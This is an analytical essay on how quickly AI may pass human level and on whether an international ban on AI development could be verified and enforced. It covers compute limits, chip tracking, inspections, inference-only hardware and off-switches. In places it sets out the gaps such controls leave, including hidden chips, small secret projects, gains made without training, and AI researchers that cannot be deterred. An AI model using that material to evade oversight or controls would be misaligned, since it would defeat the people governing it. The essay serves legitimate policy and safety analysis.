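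ARC-AGI-3 has a much better human baseline, because ARC Prize tested members of the public on it. According to ARC Prize's April 2026 figures, the best model at the March release scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September on the Standard harness. With OpenAI's own harness, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person. AI therefore went from almost complete failure to better than a typical person in about six months, though only at one kind of puzzle. These results don't show how Astra compares with the best human players.

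METR instead measures a model's time horizon. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Other 2026 estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a month's progress at the faster rate.

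By May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A difference between, say, 20 and 30 hours would therefore mean little.

METR bases its time horizon on how long people with the relevant skills take to finish each task, so it doesn't measure the range from weak to strong human performers. A weak performer might never finish a 16-hour task. One way to get a crossing time from these data is to pick two task lengths, such as an hour of skilled work and a month of it (about 167 hours). Getting from one to the other takes 7.4 doublings of the time horizon, which is 1.8 years if each doubling takes 89 days, or 4 years if each takes 196. This assumes that the trend continues, because a month is far beyond what METR could reliably measure in May.

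### What this implies for general AI

In her essay on the slow traversal of human level, Grace argues that general AI will also take some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. If many separate skills each cross the human range gradually, at different times, combining them shouldn't make overall performance rise much faster. She also sees no clear reason why a more general method would improve faster than a narrow one.

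Grace also gives reasons for doubt. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 rating points from each doubling of their hardware, while she roughly estimates that human brains would gain 300 points from each doubling in size. Doubling a brain's size is a change of about seven standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people vary. Brain size correlates at about one third with intelligence, so this suggests a gain of about two standard deviations in intelligence, which one author on chess talent equates to some 300 points. The distance from beginner to world champion is about 2,000 points, or roughly seven doublings at the human rate and at least 33 at the chess programs' rate. As Grace says, every step in this estimate is shaky, but a general AI that improved with hardware as brains seem to improve with size would cross the range far sooner than chess programs did.

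Evidence from language models suggests that the crossing takes a few years. Yudkowsky now agrees that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He adds that AI arguably reached the lower level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024, and that the time between the two levels is a small part of AI's 75-year history. If the crossing began in 2024, it had lasted about two years by late 2026. If Patel's forecast is right, the whole crossing will take about four years in AI research and up to six in everything else.

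Four to six years is a reasonable guess for a general system, but past crossings of the human range don't set a minimum. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), a review of research on human expertise, concludes that there is no meaningful lower limit on the time AI might need to become superhuman, and that AI could plausibly become a dominant actor within days or weeks. A new kind of AI might also start above the weakest humans and have less of the range left to cross.

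For some skills, the human range is very narrow. The same review cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. A tiny improvement could take an AI from worse than the readers to better than the experts, with little warning. But if the events are too chaotic to predict, the AI wouldn't gain much by passing the experts.

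Even if AI takes a long time to cross the human range, it may surpass the best humans soon after it becomes impressive. Go programs spent about 30 years within the human range, but according to Slate Star Codex, none had beaten a professional in a fair game by September 2015. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, in March 2016. Anyone who waited for a program to beat a professional before taking computer Go seriously would have had at most six months before one beat a champion.

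## Is human level harder to hit than to pass?

Human level may be harder to hit than to pass, just as it's harder for a high jumper to clear a bar by less than a centimetre than to clear it at all. Go programs passed the human champion and kept improving because nobody was trying to make them stop there. If nothing holds general AI near human level either, the period when AI is still limited, which a ban may depend on, could be very short.

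### Three targets

Someone could aim at human level in three ways, by trying to build:

- a copy of a human mind, with the whole human capability profile, weaknesses included;
- an AI that is at least as good as a human at everything;
- an AI that is as good as a human at everything, but no better.

"At least as good" is by far the widest target, because an AI meets it if none of its skills are below human level, however far some are above. A copy of a person must also share people's weaknesses, so it would need pencil and paper to multiply two four-digit numbers. An AI that is "no better" than people can work quite differently from a brain, but its builders have to keep every skill within a narrow band around human level.

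Suppose an AI has ten skills, each equally likely to be at any level from 100, the human level, to 200. If levels up to 110 count as "no better" than human, each skill has a one in ten chance of qualifying. The chance that all ten qualify is also one in ten if the skills always rise together, but one in ten billion if they are independent. Krakauer's correlations between benchmarks suggest that the real chance is somewhere in between.

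In chess, people have hit all three targets. At full strength, the program Stockfish is far better than any human. The website Lichess also offers weakened versions, and *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured one of them at a rating of about 1550, well within the human range. The Maia programs each imitate players in a particular band of ratings. But chess has precise ratings, and programmers made Stockfish superhuman before anyone weakened it. Nobody can yet measure an AI's skill at diplomacy well enough to reduce it to a competent ambassador's level.

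AI companies mostly aim to build AI that is at least as good as humans, because customers don't pay for weaknesses. People who want AI to stay limited need it to be no better than humans, at least in the dangerous skills.

### Learning from people

Language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote. A model that predicted that text perfectly would write as people do, so you might expect it to be no more capable than they are.

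Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised model. If the model learns from several players and copies them exactly, it makes each move as often as they do on average. Its expected score is therefore the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best player's.

A model doesn't have to copy people exactly, though. Suppose five weak players reach the same position. Two find the best move, and the other three each make a different blunder. A model that copies them exactly finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always plays the most common move finds it every time, because no single blunder is as common as the best move. Programmers get this behaviour by lowering the model's "temperature", a setting for how often it chooses less likely options.

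Zhang and colleagues tested this using about a billion human games from Lichess. They trained three models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The models saw the games only as written lists of moves, without a board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at various strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

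At a very low temperature, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached roughly 1500. By the usual rating formula, the first model would score more than nine points out of ten against the best player it had learned from. Most of the gain came from a few positions in which an ordinary player might blunder.

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because better players' mistakes are less varied, so a majority vote removes fewer of them, and they found less variety in those players' moves. They also say the effect removes errors and isn't evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

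Imitation can therefore take an AI somewhat past its teachers, but this gain probably disappears as the teachers improve. Imitation can also give an AI unusual breadth. The same theory shows that a model can outperform all its teachers if each is good at something different, much as a student could learn medicine from a doctor and contract law from a lawyer.

### Human judges and human designers

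People also grade much of what AI produces, and they may mark superhuman work as wrong. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines an AI that spots a cancer no human can see on a scan. If the AI is graded against human doctors' answers, its score goes down. Someone could confirm that it was right by checking a year later which patients had developed cancer, but Manheim doubts anyone would bother.

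Training AI on such grades teaches it to give the answers people expect, which could hold it near human level. But people can often recognise good work they couldn't have produced. A bad cook can tell which of two dinners is better, and by always choosing that one, he could train a cook far better than himself.

Human grading also makes it harder to notice when AI has passed human level. In chess, programs can play each other, so we can measure how much better than people they are. In a field without contests or objective outcomes, the first sign of superhuman ability might be that experts disagree with the AI more often, which would be a poor warning.

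Progress might also slow near human level, an otherwise arbitrary point, because human researchers may find it harder to improve a mind as it gets close to their own level. I doubt this matters much for separate skills, because the people who programmed the best chess engines couldn't have beaten them. It could matter more for general intelligence, which nobody has yet built. The obstacle shrinks as AI takes over more of the research.

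### Checkable answers, search and copies

An AI doesn't need a human teacher or judge if a program can check its answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Someone has to supply the problems, but the program can check an answer whether or not a person could have found it.

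Search works even without more training. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of including a solution, and five thousand have a 99% chance. A program that can check the answers can then pick out the correct one.

Speed and copying matter too. If an AI matches one researcher, a thousand copies running day and night can do far more than one researcher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents worked on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

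If the two researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents had ten times as many hours, so the result doesn't show that an agent is better than a researcher per hour. But each agent hour cost only $22.50, and the company could have bought more. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic says the result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models it uses in its products.

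### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Checkable rewards can take AI past human level only if they do more than refine what the model learned from people. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing base models, trained to predict text, with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning. They used problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and their largest models had 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

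They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the one-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the score at 256 attempts.

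Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the models better at finding solutions they already had, but also made them lose some of the rarer ones.

A base model could also score well by guessing. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models could solve. The base model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results showed the same pattern, and guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes every test.

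Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, still blame guessing. They counted a problem as solved only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and found that the trained model solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. A small language model graded the reasoning, with some manual checks, so the finding depends on that model's accuracy. The manual check by Yue and colleagues is more trustworthy but covers only a few dozen problems.

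People also cite *KARL* (2026) on the other side. In that paper, a model trained to search for information did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed far more than sixteen attempts to catch up.

The best evidence of new abilities comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch, so they knew everything it had seen. They taught it to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right single letter. On the harder problems, the ordinary steps took more space than the model had, so it needed shortcuts. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model can turn "bae" straight into "a".

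The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. It first got better at the ordinary steps, then began combining them into valid shortcuts, which it reused. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result when they trained an existing language model, Qwen3-4B, to simplify logic circuits.

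These results fit together fairly well once you consider how the training works. The usual method compares the rewards of several attempts at the same problem:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the spread of rewards in the group

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future. If every attempt fails, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that these are the problems a model needs to learn from to gain new abilities.

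Cai and colleagues got around this with a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of what the model could do, gave it worked solutions to about 20 of them, and resumed reinforcement learning. This raised the average score at 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also found gains on tasks at the edge of a model's competence, but only more reliable performance on tasks the model already covered.

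Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that we can't tell whether reinforcement learning adds abilities without knowing what the base model can already do. Some of the three small models tested could perform every step of a task but didn't learn to combine the steps, because they never happened to produce a complete solution. A modest number of examples was enough for them to start learning.

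So reinforcement learning can add abilities, but they are close to ones the model already has. This makes a sudden leap from one round of training less likely. It doesn't mean AI will stop at human level, because a model can learn harder things as it improves, and nothing ties that progress to the limits of human ability. The need for a teacher could become an obstacle for the strongest AI, which has no stronger AI to learn from. But the letter-rewriting model needed no teacher, and all of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones.

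### A new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI could work like a brain, thinks the danger will come from something other than language models. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that human intelligence depends on a fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered yet. Once an AI using such a method does anything impressive, he expects that reaching superintelligence will take very little further research, perhaps zero to 30 person-years.

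Language models look impressive early because they start with what people have written. An AI that had to work everything out for itself might look useless until its learning method was nearly right, as an aeroplane with slightly too little lift stays on the runway. There would also be no particular reason for its progress to slow near human level, since it wouldn't be imitating people. If Byrnes is right, the limited stage could be a few months in which a small team has an odd program that hardly anyone has heard of.

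Critics can reply that the success of language models is the main reason to expect powerful AI soon. If those models stall, researchers must find the new method themselves, and neuroscientists have long looked for such a method in the brain without finding one. If the models don't stall, they might invent the new method, but they would presumably have to pass human researchers first, so people would get their warning from the language models.

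I find this reply only partly convincing. Language models could speed up the search by running experiments for human researchers, without being better researchers than they are. People might also find the method unaided, because the computing it needs may now be cheap. By one rough estimate, a training run with as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025, which many laboratories can afford. And a warning from one kind of AI might not help much with another. For example, a government that had learned to monitor huge data centres for language models could miss a much smaller project.

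### AI that improves AI

The strongest reason to expect AI to pass human level quickly is recursive self-improvement. As AI gets better at AI research, that research stops being limited to human-level researchers. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this, and all the figures in the table are its own.

| What Anthropic measured | Earlier | Later | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
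| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Counts lines, not their value |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, spring 2026 | "Almost certainly" overstates productivity |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 | Claude judges the success |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 | Not a speed-up of real training |
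| Chooses a better next step than the researcher did | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Only moments when the researcher had gone astray |

The training-code result is the most impressive, because a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up on the same task. This kind of task also suits AI best, since the goal is fixed and success can be measured by timing the code.

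The result on choosing the next step is much less impressive than it sounds. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, so the models' suggestions were compared with choices that looked poor in hindsight. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, a Claude judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Even so, the rise from 51% to 64% in five months suggests the models' judgement is improving.

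Anthropic argues that a lack of judgement might not matter much, because great new ideas in AI are years apart and most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This may well be true, but it leaves open how much faster the whole process becomes. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median person estimated that AI let them produce four times as much. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

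The effect on the pace of progress seems to be smaller still, with eight times as much code apparently producing about twice as much progress, or less. METR estimated in October that benchmark scores at Anthropic were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its report on that model's abilities and risks, found no sustained doubling of pace. The two findings are compatible, since METR's estimate was uncertain enough to allow for much less than a doubling.

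Faster progress also doesn't prove that AI improvement can sustain itself. Suppose a month of human research makes AI good enough to add half a month of progress, which makes it good enough to add another quarter of a month, and so on. The total approaches two months but never exceeds it. If each addition were at least as large as the one before, the total would grow without limit. A single estimate that progress has nearly doubled is consistent with either case.

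The slowest part of research limits its pace, as in any work done in stages. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes about 3.6 times as fast. As long as people do that 20%, no AI could make research more than five times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. But if AI took over the remaining 20% at ten times human speed, the speedup would jump from 3.6 to 10 times, even though the AI had become no better at the other 80%.

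## What does a ban on AI development have to do?

Anyone who wants to ban AI development before AI takes over the rest of AI research has four tasks:

- define what the ban forbids;
- find the chips and the people that forbidden work would require;
- check that everyone complies;
- respond when someone doesn't.

The same four tasks are easy for a council that closes a bridge, because everyone knows where the bridge is and can see who is on it. AI development is much harder to see, because a data centre used to train a forbidden model looks the same from the street as one used to answer customers' questions.

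The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has published a draft treaty that covers all four tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition and govern it through a small executive council. The goal is for every other country to join eventually. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

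### Defining what the ban forbids

Campaigners often say they want to ban superintelligence, but a rule that bans only the finished machine can't be enforced until someone has built one, and by then the ban has failed. A law against causing car crashes has the same problem, since it can only punish drivers afterwards. Governments therefore also set speed limits, which police can check on any car before it crashes. A ban on AI development likewise has to limit something inspectors can check before superintelligence exists.

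Developers could test a model repeatedly during training and stop if it became too capable. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such tests are not yet developed enough to establish many important properties of a model.

MIRI's draft instead limits things that inspectors can count. The main one is the compute that goes into training a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations:

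- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft forbids training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone can train a model without asking.

The draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

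Suppose each H100 does 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, about half its top speed at low numerical precision.

| H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3 hours |

The 16-chip limit enforces the upper threshold fairly well, because someone who stayed within the limit would need two years to reach that threshold. It does much less to enforce the lower threshold, which someone with 16 chips would pass in a week without any inspector knowing.

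Frontier developers are far above both thresholds. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, told Nautilus that training Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, that is over 1,000 times the upper threshold.

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and set a low limit in their draft. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models that weren't quite the best at the time, took roughly four and five times as much compute as the draft would allow. People could keep using models like these, but nobody could train another. Not knowing the threshold for danger makes a ban broader and more expensive, but a ban is still possible because the limit can be set well below where the danger might begin.

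A compute limit also gets weaker as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over six years someone could train a model as capable as Astra without exceeding the upper threshold. A single discovery can be worth years of ordinary progress. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required to about a seventh.

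The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or make the ban harder to verify, but it would still allow work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. This line is much harder to draw than a compute limit, because someone who finds a more efficient way to train a medical model may have found a more efficient way to train every model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how to check compliance with such a ban, but leaves open which research it should cover.

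### Finding the chips

Making AI chips is hard to hide. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and it gets its mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. *AI breakout time* points out that a $400 million purchase is much easier to trace than a $40,000 one. China has come closest to making chips without foreign help, but Fithian says it can build only the second-best type of printing machine and still has to buy other parts abroad.

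Existing chips are a bigger problem because someone has to find them. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police combine sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, insider tips and surprise inspections. Fithian adds that companies have a strong reason to declare their chips to the tax authorities, since they can write off the cost. This is all ordinary administration and detective work, though on a large scale.

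Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, claims that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. If the world has 20 million AI chips, each as fast as an H100, and a government hides 0.1% of them, those 20,000 chips could pass MIRI's upper threshold in 14 hours but would need roughly two years to match Astra's training run. So controlling 99.9% of chips would be enough to prevent a quick jump past today's best models, but not to enforce a limit as low as the one in MIRI's draft.

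Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to make sure the chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing security cameras. A less intrusive method is for each chip to prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within that time can't be more than 150 kilometres from the server. But each chip signs its answers with a secret code, and if someone extracted that code, another device could answer in the chip's place. This method therefore probably needs chips that are harder to tamper with.

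### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector who knows where a chip is still has to find out whether it is training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to do this.

One way to check compliance is for a data centre to record everything its chips do and for inspectors to rerun a random sample of the work to see whether the record is true. If 1% of the entries were false, inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching at least one by rerunning 300. The data centre then has to show that its unchecked hours are too few to train a forbidden model. The mathematics is simple, but the inspectors need a computer that both sides trust not to leak the secrets in the work, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve.

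A ban could also limit how much data can flow in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. When many groups of chips train a large model together, they have to keep exchanging adjustments to it. For a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, one full exchange might be 200 gigabytes. If each group could send only one megabyte a second, that exchange would take more than two days, and a training run needs thousands of exchanges. The same connection could still deliver a long novel's worth of answers to customers every second. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. But researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so the limit might have to get stricter over time.

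A third method puts a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor could, for example, check the chip's memory against the work the owner has declared. Its casing would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

They also consider watching a data centre's electricity use, but doubt that this would catch a government that was trying to disguise its training.

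Most of the methods in their report will take years to develop, but inspectors who can walk around a data centre and ask questions often don't need them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, where they could read internal messages, work logs and code, but not change anything, using monitoring systems that the companies already run. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, look at less intrusive checks that the United States could put in place within about a year to learn where exported chips are, who is using them and what for. They think the same checks could help to monitor a future treaty.

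### Finding the researchers

Chip inspections won't reliably catch research into better training methods, because much of it takes very little hardware. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. MIRI's draft would let anyone own 16, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

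The researchers themselves may be easier to find. Scher estimates that the number of people who could contribute to frontier AI is in the thousands or tens of thousands. He lists 28 measures, including:

- rewards for people who report secret projects, modelled on an American financial regulator that gives them 10–30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out over $2 billion;
- full-time inspectors at AI companies, like those the United States has stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978;
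- short-notice searches of any site, a right that exists under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though no country has ever used it;
- AI that reads a company's code and reports only whether it breaks the rules.

The first three need agreement and money but no new technology. The last needs an AI that inspectors can trust and programmers can't trick.

Informers are much more likely to expose large secret projects than small ones. If each member of a project independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 500 members would have a 99% chance of exposure that year, while a project with five would have a 5% chance. Large training runs take many people, so informers would help expose projects that could use a discovery, but would do little to expose a small group that might make one.

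Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a researcher with 16 chips may not be able to tell which discoveries would work at a larger scale. A ban would also deter most people from frontier research. Scher guesses that effort would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls this speculative.

That guess is about people. If AI systems do most of the research by the time a ban begins, the threat of prison won't deter them, and inspectors can't offer them a reward for confessing. AI systems are also easier to copy and hide than people. But Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human researchers.

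### Chips that can't practically train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and Krueger, proposed a "hardwired" pause of about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make inference-only chips, which can only run finished models. Owners would gradually retire the older chips, so inspectors would eventually have far fewer to watch.

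This is possible because training a model repeatedly changes its internal numbers, or weights, while running it only reads them. A chip could leave out or restrict the operations that training requires, or run only officially approved models. It could also have one model's weights built into its circuits, so that training couldn't change them.

A company called Taalas already makes a chip of this last kind, the HC1. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the HC1 runs one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Taalas claims it is 74 times as fast as an ordinary Nvidia chip, but nobody had tested that claim independently. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, so engineers would still have to show that the approach works at that size.

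Such chips currently have a commercial drawback, because a better model soon makes them obsolete. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by three of the plan's authors, points out that a pause would remove this drawback because no better model would appear. Customers could keep the benefits of existing AI, perhaps at a lower price. The article also suggests internationally governed "preserves" where scientists could still use the older chips for openly declared research.

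The advantage over inspections is that an inference-only chip is of little use for training even if someone steals it or a government leaves the treaty. But until factories have made enough of the new chips, governments have to monitor the old ones with methods that Fithian says are still in development. He thinks the methods needn't be perfect, because the violation that matters most would require diverting more than 100,000 chips for months while pretending to use them for something else.

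That argument gets weaker if training keeps getting more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, after ten years two chips could do what takes 100,000 today. Progress would probably be much slower during a pause, partly because nobody could test new ideas at scale. But by the plan's own account, the pause could last a decade or more only if efficiency doesn't improve too quickly, and cheating would become easier to hide as efficiency improved.

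### Responding to violations

Inspections can reveal a secret violation, but they can't stop a government that expels the inspectors and begins training openly. In that case, MIRI's draft would have the other countries start with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then escalate to other means of disrupting the project, as countries have done to stop nuclear weapons programmes. None of this requires a new invention, but governments have to be willing to act in time.

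How much warning a ban gives depends on what hardware a violator can get. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft is weak here, because it lets existing chips keep running. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept a shorter warning so that people can keep using AI.

The warning could also shrink during the ban. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if countries keep buying chips while the best models stay the same, a country that starts cheating will reach the old frontier sooner. A country that had doubled its stock of chips could do the same training in half the time. A hardwired pause largely avoids this, because the new chips can't practically train anything.

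Another way to gain time is to make chips stop working unless someone keeps renewing their authorisation. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each new chip. Each circuit would check for a current authorisation and block essential operations without one, so defeating a single circuit wouldn't unlock the chip. Several governments could share control of the authorisations. The design wouldn't affect chips already in use.

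Scher and colleagues say their agreement could fail mainly if a country stays outside it or a member runs a secret project with its government's support. They say it is hard to predict how well their measures would prevent either. Suspicion alone could end the ban, since leaders who suspected a secret project might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

### What the limits miss

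Any limit that inspectors can measure will forbid some harmless AI and, more seriously, allow some dangerous AI. For example, a weather model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would exceed MIRI's upper threshold, though it couldn't threaten anyone.

A training limit doesn't apply to improvements made without training. For example, changing only the harness raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Developers can also let a model think for longer or run more copies of it. All of these methods work on inference-only chips.

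Inference can also contribute to training. Inference-only chips could produce the many attempts that reinforcement learning requires, and a small number of hidden chips could do the rest of the training. Even the HC1 has some memory for small adjustments to its built-in model, though another chip would have to compute them.

MIRI's limits also depend on dangerous AI needing a great deal of compute. It may need much less if Byrnes is right that a simpler, brain-like learning method has yet to be discovered. By a common but very uncertain estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁴ in 30 years. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could therefore reach adult ability using about the amount of compute at which the draft's prohibition begins, which 16 chips could supply in two years. Scher and colleagues recognise that their agreement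 would fail if a method that needs much less compute succeeded, which is another reason they want to restrict research.

Another gap, which may already matter, is that the draft controls training but mostly leaves existing models alone. Scher and colleagues say that if someone has already trained an AI that can do much of AI research, governments will also have to control how people use it, which would be more invasive. They wrote this in 2025, before METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold for such research. A ban that began now might have to include some of the controls the draft was meant to avoid.

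Other rules would catch more than a FLOP limit does, but each would also stop more useful work or expose more secrets. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as a stopgap, requiring AI companies to use all of their compute to serve customers, which would leave none for their own models to do research. The inspectors that AI Frontiers proposes could check for AI-run research directly by reading the logs.

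### What people would have to invent

| Task | What people can do now | What would need development |
|---|---|---|
| Define forbidden training | Set a low compute limit | A way to predict which training is dangerous |
| Define forbidden research | Ban broad categories | A narrower rule that still works |
| Find the chips | Follow records and search buildings | Chips that can prove where they are |
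| Check what chips do | Put inspectors in data centres | Checks that don't expose secrets |
| Find the researchers | Interview them and reward informers | A way to detect very small projects |
| End the supply of training chips | Stop the factories | Inference-only chips for the largest models |
| Respond to violations | Use sanctions or force | Off-switches, which would help but aren't essential |

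Governments can often do without new technology by accepting stricter terms. For example, they don't need chips that verify their location if they let foreign inspectors watch every rack, or to know exactly which models are dangerous if they accept a very low compute limit. New technology would mainly make a ban cheaper and less intrusive, and so easier to accept.

Small secret research projects are an exception. No treaty makes them visible, and searching every home and office for 16 chips would be intolerable even if it worked. For now, governments can at best make such research rare and stop anyone from using its results on a large scale.

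Scher and colleagues don't think governments are ready to agree to their draft. They propose introducing it in stages, beginning with transparency and other steps that build confidence, and adding the more burdensome restrictions as political support grows. The early stages are easier, but while they last, chips spread, training becomes more efficient and governments may build secret data centres.

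The hardest science comes at the end of the ban. Before the ban is lifted, Scher and colleagues might want to see researchers solve problems in AI alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend) for years in a row, and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. Anyone who wants to build superintelligence safely without a ban has to solve the same problem in less time.

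## Is banning AI easier for people than building it?

Governments already know how to do most of the work a ban requires, such as inspecting buildings and tracing purchases, but nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that reliably does what people intend. This is a reason to think a ban would be easier for people, though not a conclusive one.

Banning AI is probably easier than building it safely if the ban has to last only a few years. It's much less clear that a ban is easier if it has to last for decades, or if the alternative is building AI at all, safely or not. Enforcing a ban may take less skill than building AI, but the ban has to hold everywhere for as long as it is needed.

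### Why a ban looks easier

Grace answers the worry that regulators don't understand AI by pointing out that it takes less knowledge to break a car than to make it run well. A project has many more ways to fail than to succeed, so clumsy rules usually slow it down, often without anyone intending it. People have also held back genetic engineering just by disliking it, without knowing how it works.

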